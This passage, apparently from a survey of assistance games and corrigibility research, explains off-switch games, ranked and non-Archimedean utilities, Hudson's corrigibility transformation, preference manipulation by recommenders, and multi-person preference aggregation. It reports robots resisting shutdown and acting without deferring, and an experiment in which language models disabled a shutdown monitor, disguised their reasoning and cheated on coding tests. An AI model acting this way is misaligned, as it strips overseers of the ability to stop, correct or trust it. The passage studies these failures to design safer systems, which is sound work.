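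Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculates how much harm such an error can do. In his example, a robot can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky job is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person, Anna, knows which. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot believes the risky job is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot does the risky job whatever anyone tells it, because it believes that job is worth at least 2, and the safe job is worth only 1. The results below assume that Anna gives the best possible orders.

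| Robot | Risky job is really worth | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | 45% | 2 |
| Working | −50 | 45% | 1 |
| Faulty | 2 | 5% | 2 |
| Faulty | −50 | 5% | −50 |

The average is −1.05, so Anna would be better off without the robot. An off switch she can press partway through the risky job doesn't help. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it ignores her. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this robot because the theorem assumes the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

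More uncertainty would fix this fault. A robot that allowed a 10 per cent chance of a sign error would value the risky job at 2 − 41.6θ on average, and would listen to Anna about θ. But its designers would have to think of sign errors beforehand. Carey objects that they would need to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable.

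He also found a gap in the check that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys for a while and tests whether its model explains the orders. Suppose a robot cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both as the same. It will predict every order and pass the test, then stop obeying and take the worse action every time.

Carey's alternative is to program the robot to obey the switch regardless of what it believes. Anna can then order the safe job and switch the robot off if it starts the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot still prefers not to be stopped, and it will do the risky job without giving her a chance to press the switch if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down causes other problems. With a reward of 100, even a working robot heads straight for the switch and does no useful work. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects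 to lose, it becomes indifferent to being shut down, and tiny gains or losses determine what it does. In Carey's example, it accepts the switch when avoiding it would reduce its payoff by 0.01 and avoids the switch when doing so would increase its payoff by 0.01.

Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. He thinks this is feasible but leaves open how to do it.

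### When the game goes on and questions cost something

Even with correct beliefs, a robot may have reason to stay on because it could be useful later. Rachel Freedman and Gleave imagine a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. If there were only one round, shutting down would be its best choice. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and ask about the other action. If it thinks that action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, staying on has an expected value of 49.5, because it has a half chance of earning 99 and can otherwise shut down for 0. Shutting down immediately is worth 0.

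Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. A rational person who dislikes the proposal but wants the robot's help later will say "wait". If she says "shut down", the robot can infer that it has nothing else worth offering, so it has no reason to disobey.

The repair depends on Anna never confusing the two answers. Suppose she says "shut down" whenever the second action is bad, but also, by mistake, 10 per cent of the time when it is good. After a shutdown order, the probability that the second action is good is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or one in eleven. If she would answer a further question correctly, staying on is worth 99/11 = 9 units. The robot will therefore disobey unless disobeying loses more than 9 units, even though ten in eleven shutdown orders are right. If the robot expects to work for her longer,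 a smaller chance of error is enough to make it stay on.

People make fewer mistakes about small, simple steps than about long plans, so Freedman and Gleave consider a robot that asks before each step. But longer jobs then require more questions. A household robot that asked permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion would be practically useless.

A helpful robot asks fewer questions when asking reduces the payoff. In the kitchen example, if each question reduces the payoff by one unit, the robot asks a person who never errs only while it is less than 90 per cent sure that she likes yellow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a robot with no uncertainty never defers if asking reduces the payoff at all, even when the person is rational.

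Gleave doubts that strict obedience to correction is desirable, and would rather have a robot that asks only when it is really unsure, provided it judges its own uncertainty well. Freedman and Gleave point out that their disobedient robots usually pause, gather information or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out the vetoed plan. That is reassuring only if the robot's beliefs are sound. The robot in the 100-round game ignores the shutdown order but learns from it that its proposal was bad, whereas Carey's faulty robot goes ahead with the job that Anna tried to stop.

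### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Deference can also fail when no one holds faulty beliefs or makes mistakes and deferring carries no penalty. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0. Her assistant knows only whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

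| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average with version 2.0, so she agrees. Across both versions, the pair earn an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

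The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0, so their average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. Under these policies, the assistant acts without asking half the time, and in half of those cases she would have stopped it if she had known which code it was about to run.

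If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it could always defer, and they would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, if one side knows everything the other knows, as the person does in the original off-switch game, that side can make all the decisions without loss. A machine that knew everything the person knew would never need to defer to her, even if neither of them knew the whole truth.

Garber and colleagues found that a machine does not always defer more as the person learns more. Their counterexample has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

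| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks her before running anything. She agrees only when the version is 2.0, and they earn 1 on average. If she sees the whole number, she can also recognize version 1.1, where type B is worth running. Always asking would then earn 7/6 on average, but the best assistant earns 4/3 by running type A at once and asking only about type B. It therefore asks her half as often, even though she knows more.

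Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant decides whether to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, and only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. An assistant that can distinguish between few, some and many bugs does best to defer in the first two cases. One that cannot tell "some" from "many" does best to defer only when there are few, so it defers in a third of cases instead of two thirds. Limited communication can reduce deference too. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant sees one of three things. It always defers if it can send no information or can report exactly what it saw, but if it has only two possible messages, it may hardly ever defer.

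These policies earn the highest possible payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff may leave out things the person cares about. If it does, she loses the chance to object. They don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also cite a related theorem by Scott Emmons and colleagues showing that an assistant can gain from limiting what the person observes.

### Ranked values

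Other researchers have looked for deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty about human preferences. Many start from the requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues listed in 2015 for what they called a *corrigible* machine. Such a machine shuts down when asked, doesn't try to prevent or provoke the request, builds only machines that also behave this way, and otherwise does its job.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward can guarantee all of this in every environment. The environments in his proof are harsh ones, in which a machine can replace its own reward with a larger one and some catastrophes score above zero. He therefore gives the machine five separate values, in order of importance:

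1. deferring to the person
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The machine adds up the values, weighted so that lower-ranked ones cannot outweigh higher-ranked ones. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 600, 400, 300, 200 and 1. Deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, so acting without waiting loses 1,200 points. It can gain at most 600 on truthfulness, 200 on avoiding irreversible effects and 20 on the task. Nayebi proves that with such weights the machine always waits in the single-round game, regardless of how much it has left to learn, how reliable the person is, or how unevenly information is divided between them.

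The proof assumes that the task reward has a limit and that the machine represents the other four values correctly. A second theorem allows for small errors in learning and planning, but its guarantee can be weak. With these weights, an error of 0.01 in the learned value of deference becomes an error of 6 points. Even if everything else were exact, the theorem would guarantee only that failures happen less than about 26 per cent of the time. Raising all the weights together hardly helps, because it also magnifies the error. Nayebi extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to machines that copy themselves. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine that an attacker has modified will ever stop being corrigible.

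If a machine always waits for a person's decision, the outcome depends on her judgment. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit to the person are logically independent. To prove that his machine does no harm on average, he has to assume that the person switches it off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is harmless on average. His machine would also have the same problem as the household robot that asks about every mug.

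### Obedience that no amount of work can outweigh

Nayebi's weights depend on a limit to what the task can be worth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a machine whose remaining tasks are together worth more than obedience. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 100 and each task is worth 10, a machine with eleven tasks left does better to disobey. An infinite bonus for obedience would prevent this, but infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 3, so a good job and a bad one would score the same and the machine would be useless.

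The paper proposes ranking options by obedience first and by task performance only when there is a tie, much as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first ones match. Such utilities are called *non-Archimedean* because no number of small gains on tasks can add up to the value of obedience. The paper proves that this ranking gives the right behaviour if the machine's preference about shutdown depends on what the person has asked for. A machine that always preferred to stay on would block a shutdown order, and one that always preferred to be off would cause its own shutdown.

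The proof assumes that the shutdown order is clear and that obeying it is independent of the task's value. The surroundings must also be able to cope with a sudden stop, as an aircraft can when a pilot takes over from the autopilot. According to the paper, strict priorities work badly under uncertainty. A machine that ranked "do not kill" first could never drive a car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Shutdown is less ambiguous, but strict priorities can still cause problems there. If leaving the room made Anna's robot even slightly more likely to miss a shutdown order, ranking obedience to such orders first would keep it in the room permanently.

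Its case for incomplete preferences concerns people like Anna, who cannot rank life as a pianist against life as a doctor. If the robot makes her choose, she may say pianist on Monday and doctor on Friday. The robot will then treat her as unreliable, which weakens its reason to defer. If she can say that she cannot compare the two, and she is otherwise rational, none of the robot's other options is better than deferring on every one of her utilities. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring was best, because other options may also meet this condition, and the proof doesn't show that the robot will choose deferring over them.

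### Goals that accept updates

The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) can start from almost any goal, even one unrelated to human preferences. Hudson's example is a robot crossing a grid to a target. The direct route passes a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a longer route lets the robot disable such requests first. Suppose reaching the target earns a reward of 10, the detour reduces the reward by 1, and a request comes half the time on the direct route. Hudson first lets the robot refuse requests without penalty, which removes any reason to take the detour. He then rewards each action with the value it would have had if the robot had refused, plus a small bonus, here 0.1, if the robot accepts.

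| Action | Worth under the original goal | Worth under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accepting requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refusing requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accepting requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before it acts, and its goal gives no weight to anything that happens later. A later shutdown or change of goal therefore does not reduce that reward. Hudson proves that the new goal makes the robot accept updates, and that until somebody requests one, the robot performs as well on the original goal as it did before.

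Hudson assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival and that the world responds to the machine the same way under either goal. Updates must come through a designated channel, and interfering with that channel must leave the machine at least slightly worse off. The machine also has to predict the value of each action. To make it build only corrigible machines, designers need to know which of its actions would create any other kind. These conditions don't make the original goal a good one, and Hudson acknowledges that a machine can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

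In a version of the grid experiment, robots trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while robots trained by four other methods almost never did. In a second experiment on fruit picking, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, through prompting alone. The models could pass their coding tasks only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and had been told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to. When they were instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal they did so 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none, but they still cheated on the tests in 92 per cent of cases. Hudson expects training on such goals to work more reliably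 than prompting, but he has not yet tested this on language models.

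## Preferences that people are still learning or that change

In the basic assistance game, Anna knows her reward parameters θ from the start, and they never change. Real people often have to try something, such as durian, before they know whether they like it, and they may want different things at fifty than at twenty. If Anna is still learning, there is a correct θ, but neither she nor the robot knows it yet. If her preferences change, several values of θ may be correct, and the robot's actions may affect which one she ends up with.

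### Helping someone who is still finding out

A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out with different unknown probabilities. The player wants to find the best arm without wasting pulls on the others. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds a robot that pulls the arms for a person who is still learning which one she likes. Suppose the arms are four cafés and the robot orders Anna's lunch.

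1. Anna names a café, based on the lunches she has had so far.
2. The robot orders from that café or from a different one.
3. Anna eats the lunch and finds out whether she enjoys it. The robot doesn't find out.

*Regret* measures how many enjoyable lunches Anna loses compared with always eating at the best café. If she already knew her favourite and named it more often than any other, the robot could order from the café she named most, and her expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however many lunches she ate. If she is still learning, regret has to keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of lunches.

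The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose Anna enjoys half her lunches at her usual café and would enjoy 80 per cent of those at a new one. She starts with the new café and keeps going until she has enjoyed fewer than half her lunches there. Bad luck makes her stop one time in four, and she then never goes back. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes sees her asking for the usual café every day and concludes that she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can settle permanently on the worse option. The noisily rational model doesn't describe this kind of mistake, because each repetition makes the next one more likely.

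A better robot sometimes orders from cafés that Anna didn't ask for. It keeps returning to every café, but less and less often, and otherwise orders from the one she has named most. The robot never learns how a lunch tasted. But if Anna usually names the café with the best record so far, the robot's exploration makes up for her failure to explore, and the average regret per lunch falls to zero in the long run.

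The people who learn best on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Suppose someone follows the rule *win-stay, lose-shift*, asking a robot for the same café again if she enjoyed her last lunch and for a different one at random if she didn't. By herself, she would leave even the best café after every bad lunch, and her regret would keep growing steadily. But the robot can tell from each request whether she enjoyed the previous meal, so it has as much information as she has and can follow the best possible strategy on her behalf.

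Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people choosing among four arms for 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of person. The table shows how many rewards the robot added or lost over the 50 rounds.

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the option with the best record, sometimes a random one | +2.1 | −4.0 |
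| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Takes each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Favours options that could plausibly be very good, with some errors | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.7 | −1.5 |

With the right robot, the win-stay, lose-shift person had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the nearly optimal learner had alone. The robot slightly hurt that learner because the robot's training was only approximate. People who chose more predictably tended to be easier to help. Across the strategies, people whose first five choices carried more information about the best option had lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

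The researchers also prove that the robot needs a minimum amount of this information. To pick the best of 16 options with at most a 10 per cent chance of error, for example, it needs at least 0.9 × log₂16 − 1 = 2.6 bits from the person's choices, which takes at least three yes-or-no answers.

Win-stay, lose-shift is less attractive when the robot can't overrule a request, because Anna then has to eat the lunch she requests, even if she requested it only to inform the robot. In one such version, either the robot ordered or it let the person order. The robot first ordered the different options for her, then let her order and watched what she chose, and finally kept ordering what it took to be her favourite.

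The robot doesn't always need an exact model of how someone learns. The robot trained for the learner in the first row of the table helped all four imperfect learners, but the one trained for the learner in the last row made three of them worse off. Since all the people were simulated, the experiment can't show which row real people resemble.

### Which self should decide?

The café problem has a right answer because Anna's tastes stay the same while she discovers them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had a harder problem. He struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), he explains that he would currently dislike having less time for his friends, but that he had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with him. His present values therefore counted against adopting, even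 though he would probably have values that favoured it once he became a parent.

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self, as chief executive, decides for all of them. She uses her own current beliefs about what will happen, but judges each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that the different selves give it. Those utilities must be on a common scale, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide.

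Suppose Anna is deciding whether to have a child, and only two selves matter.

| | Anna now | Anna later, living that life |
|---|---|---|
| Has a child | 4 | 10 |
| Has no child | 8 | 8 |

If the later self has weight w, having a child is worth 4(1 − w) + 10w = 4 + 6w, and having none is worth 8. Anna should have the child if w is more than two thirds.

The calculation leaves out how Anna the parent would rate a life without her child. She might rate it 1 and be very glad of her decision. Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is still a bad reason, because the self who gives that low rating exists only if Anna has the child. The relevant comparison is between the 10 that one later self would give her own life and the 8 that the other would give hers.

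The result then depends on w. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share the present self's memories, beliefs and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices benefit the present self. He admits in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room".

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks Pettigrew's theory leaves too much undecided. Her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses his example of Fernando, who can sign away a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but expects that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri adds Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer the charity later. If both give more weight to their present selves, Fernando must choose the charity and Fernanda the portraits. Burri finds it at least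 as reasonable for Fernanda to favour her later, morally better preferences. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this only if it is combined with a view about which preferences are better.

That freedom is tolerable when Anna sets the weights in her own life. If a robot sets them, it chooses which version of Anna to serve, and Russell's first principle, that the robot should satisfy her preferences, doesn't determine which version it should choose.

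### When changing a person pays

A robot that aims to satisfy Anna's preferences at each moment can get her what she wants, or it can change what she wants into something easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) studies this problem by extending the Markov decision process so that each action can affect the person's θ as well as the state of the world. θ covers anything that affects how she judges events, including beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, so a single event can have several scores, one for each θ she might come to have.

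In their simplest example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a believer or keeps him one, and not showing them returns him to his natural state.

| | Natural Bob's score | Converted Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores that Bob gives at each step. If it always shows him the theories, it gets −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, or −100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps. If it never does, it gets 10H. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but converting him scores higher over three (100 against 30). A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he strongly objects at first. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have a similar objective,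 because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment.

If natural Bob may make his −100 more negative to prevent the conversion, on the grounds that it ignores the years he would spend as a believer, then converted Bob may raise his own score to bring the conversion about. Neither would ever have a reason to stop adjusting his score.

The system knows exactly what Bob wants before and after his conversion, so uncertainty about his preferences doesn't cause this problem. An off switch would protect him only before the conversion, because afterwards he wouldn't want to press it.

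### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. Two of their other examples help show the objectives' weaknesses. In one, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. In the other, clickbait pleases readers at first but later leaves them disillusioned with the whole service.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
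|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | Converted | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Bob as he ends up | Converted, even in one step | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Initial | Bob as he starts | Left alone | Would keep a Bob who starts as a believer that way; pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the system | Left alone | Also pushes Derek into poetry |
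| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how he develops | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Bob now, for the next step only | Left alone, unless already a believer | Chooses clickbait; can't plan |
| Privileged | One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| Unanimous | Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

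The final-reward objective resembles the usual training of language models, in which people rate an answer after it has affected them. Under the two most cautious objectives, the AI avoids harming Bob or Derek because it does very little. In the five examples for which the researchers list the best policies, the AI never acts under the constrained objective and acts in only one example under the unanimous objective. Such inaction would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change them.

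Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead won't convert Bob under the real-time objective, but it will choose clickbait. A system that plans further ahead accounts for the later downsides of clickbait, but it also has an incentive to convert Bob.

Another example has the same scores as Bob's, but the opposite answer seems right. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana and the natural Bob, but no rule based only on the scores can give both answers.

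A fuller description could separate the two cases, for instance by recording that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences, so Bob could say beforehand that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. This works less well for Diana, whose two selves may disagree about the nudging itself.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat regulating such influence as the main task of alignment. They want people's values to develop in ways those people would endorse on reflection, with good information and without manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately, so a ban on all influence would be too broad. Their standard gives a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, but a designer who applies it must still decide which self's reflection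 counts.

### Measured shifts in opinion

Experiments have measured changes in political opinions more often than changes in what people want from life. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested an assistant that offered slanted suggestions for completing sentences, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants' own views moved towards the assistant's. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News' report on the study's publication in March 2026. Scientific American reported that participants tended not to notice the change and that warning them about the bias didn't prevent it.

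Open argument seems to have less effect. In an experiment with 266 people on debating controversial topics with an opinionated language model, described in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants' views hardly changed, though the shifts were larger when the model had personal information about them. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* tested opinions on ranked-choice voting, which few people know well. Slanted information had a strong effect and a flattering tone a smaller one, but both had less effect on people who had come across the policy before. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain why opinions shift, since the writing assistant changed opinions on the death penalty, a familiar topic. People may resist an opponent's argument more than a sentence they have helped to write.

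Some influence may be welcome, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to look for it. Participants discuss one of twelve policy topics with one of six language models, while a control group chats about travel. The researchers compare the resulting changes in opinion with those from deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue after balanced briefings. Designers can measure how similar the changes are, but a model could move people to the same opinions by misleading them.

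The evidence on recommender systems is disputed. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that either platform traps people in filter bubbles. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue that switching an algorithm off is the wrong way to test for its effects if they persist afterward.

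In 2023, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change significantly.

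Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other 3,759 users. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists' accounts, and they kept following those accounts after it was off. This is a plausible reason why the Meta study found no effect, but there are others. The platforms differ, and people who had chosen X's chronological feed over the default may be easier to influence than those who hadn't. The experiment also doesn't show that changing people's opinions improved the algorithm's results. The algorithm could have produced the same shift simply by promoting posts that attracted attention.

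Changes in behaviour are even harder to interpret because the recommender is learning too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign promoted socially beneficial content. Users became more engaged and stayed so after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that the increase lasted because the recommender had learned from their responses during the campaign and chose better-matched content afterwards. Someone may therefore watch different videos for months because the recommender has become better at matching their tastes, even if those tastes haven't changed.

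## Acting for many people at once

Suppose Anna now shares her flat and her robot with Ben, who wants curry on the nights when she wants fish. In the basic assistance game, the person and the robot have the same reward, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. With two people, the robot has to combine two rewards into one, and each person would like the combined reward to favor their own preferences.

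### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that there is essentially one way to combine different people's preferences. His theorem has three conditions (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025, *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*).

- Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The robot's ranking on behalf of the group meets them too.
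- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the robot. If someone also strictly prefers it, so does the robot. This is the *Pareto* condition.

Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. The robot's policy then maximises the expected value of

w₁ × Anna's utility + w₂ × Ben's utility

for some positive weights. Mongin (1994) gives a version with a weaker Pareto condition, in which the robot only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is. That still yields a weighted sum, but no longer guarantees positive weights.

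The proof is short. Give each person's worst evening a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Let V(a, b) be the robot's score for an evening worth a to Anna and b to Ben, with V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

- heads gives (a, b), tails gives (0, 0)
- heads gives (a, 0), tails gives (0, b)

In both tosses, Anna has an even chance of a or 0, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0. Neither minds which toss the robot uses, so the robot must value the tosses equally, and V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). Anna is also indifferent between getting a for certain and getting her best evening with probability a. Ben's evening is the same in both cases, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for Ben gives V(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b, where w₁ is V(1, 0) and w₂ is V(0, 1).

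Some critics reject the conditions. If the robot has one concert ticket and the weights are equal, giving the ticket to Anna scores the same as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case to argue that a group's ranking need not satisfy independence.

A weighted sum also weakens the robot's reason to obey an order from one person. Suppose yellow paint in the kitchen is worth −6 to Anna and 10 to Ben, with equal weights. When Anna reaches for the off switch, the robot learns that she dislikes yellow, but the total is still positive, so it has a reason to keep painting. The argument for deference assumed that her decision would match the sign of the robot's whole reward, but here it matches only the sign of her part.

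### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared beliefs, but people seldom share all their beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, show what happens without that assumption. In their example, with the names changed here, a robot will divide a cake between Anna and Ben. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Anna is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one.

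If the robot always splits the cake, Anna and Ben each expect 20. If it gives Anna the whole cake when it sees red and Ben the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before the cake arrives, both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights lead to this policy. Whatever the colour, the robot gives Ben the whole cake if Anna's weight is below a third, splits it if her weight is between a third and two thirds, and gives Anna all of it if her weight is above two thirds. At exactly a third or two thirds, the robot could break the tie by colour, but Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that either Anna or Ben would still expect no more than 20.

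The best policies instead multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. Starting from equal weights, a red cake changes them to

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Anna and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Ben,

or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. The whole cake for Anna now scores 27, against 20 for a split. The robot also uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that person. If the two agree about everything, their weights never move and Harsanyi's formula returns. Small disagreements may change nothing either. Had Anna been 60 per cent sure of red and Ben 60 per cent sure of green, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and splitting would still win by 20 to 18.

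An early form of the result appeared in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Desai and colleagues later tested it in a simulated grid world with two owners. One wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a move failed one time in five. In a world where moves always worked, the robot set off for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. By then, the second owner's weight relative to the first's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). In a world where moves could fail, the first failure permanently reduced the first owner's weight to zero.

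That is harsh on someone who was only too confident about ice. Both owners accept the deal beforehand because each expects to win, but Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the loser may be tempted to end the cooperation. The result also requires the owners to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, since people often change their minds when they learn that someone else sees things differently. They still hope that such agreements could make two nations more willing to share a powerful AI system than to race to build separate ones.

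### Why people exaggerate

So far the robot has known what Anna and Ben want. If it has to learn this from their behaviour, they have a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) defines a game in which the robot maximises a combination of everyone's rewards, usually the sum, while each person maximises only their own.

Suppose the robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that people choose when they control it. Anna likes 18 degrees and Ben likes 22, so if both choose honestly, the robot sets it to 20. If Ben chooses 26 instead, the average is 22, which is what he wants. Anna can respond by choosing something colder. On a dial that runs from 5 to 30 degrees, Anna ends up choosing 6 and Ben 30, for an average of 18. Anna gets the temperature she wants only because the dial has more room at the cold end.

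The same trick works on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the average features of the demonstrations it receives. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that the best demonstration for one of N people comes as close as possible to

N × (the features that person wants) − (the sum of everyone else's features).

A computer can quickly find the most useful way for a person to exaggerate her preferences, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent people from doing it. Exaggeration doesn't always help, though. In one simulation, honesty was a person's best strategy when her tastes partly overlapped with the other person's, but not when the two had nothing in common.

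Combining demonstrations more cleverly can't solve the problem in general. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard considered procedures in which everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. He proved that if such a procedure involves no chance and has more than two possible outcomes, one person decides everything. In 1978 he showed that if such a procedure does use chance, it can only be a random mixture of rules limited to two outcomes and rules under which a single person chooses from a menu.

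One such procedure is to draw a name from a hat and let that person decide. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, but the procedure misses compromises, as in this choice of restaurant.

| | Anna | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish restaurant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pizzeria | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Curry house | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pizzeria has the highest total, but whoever wins the draw will choose something else.

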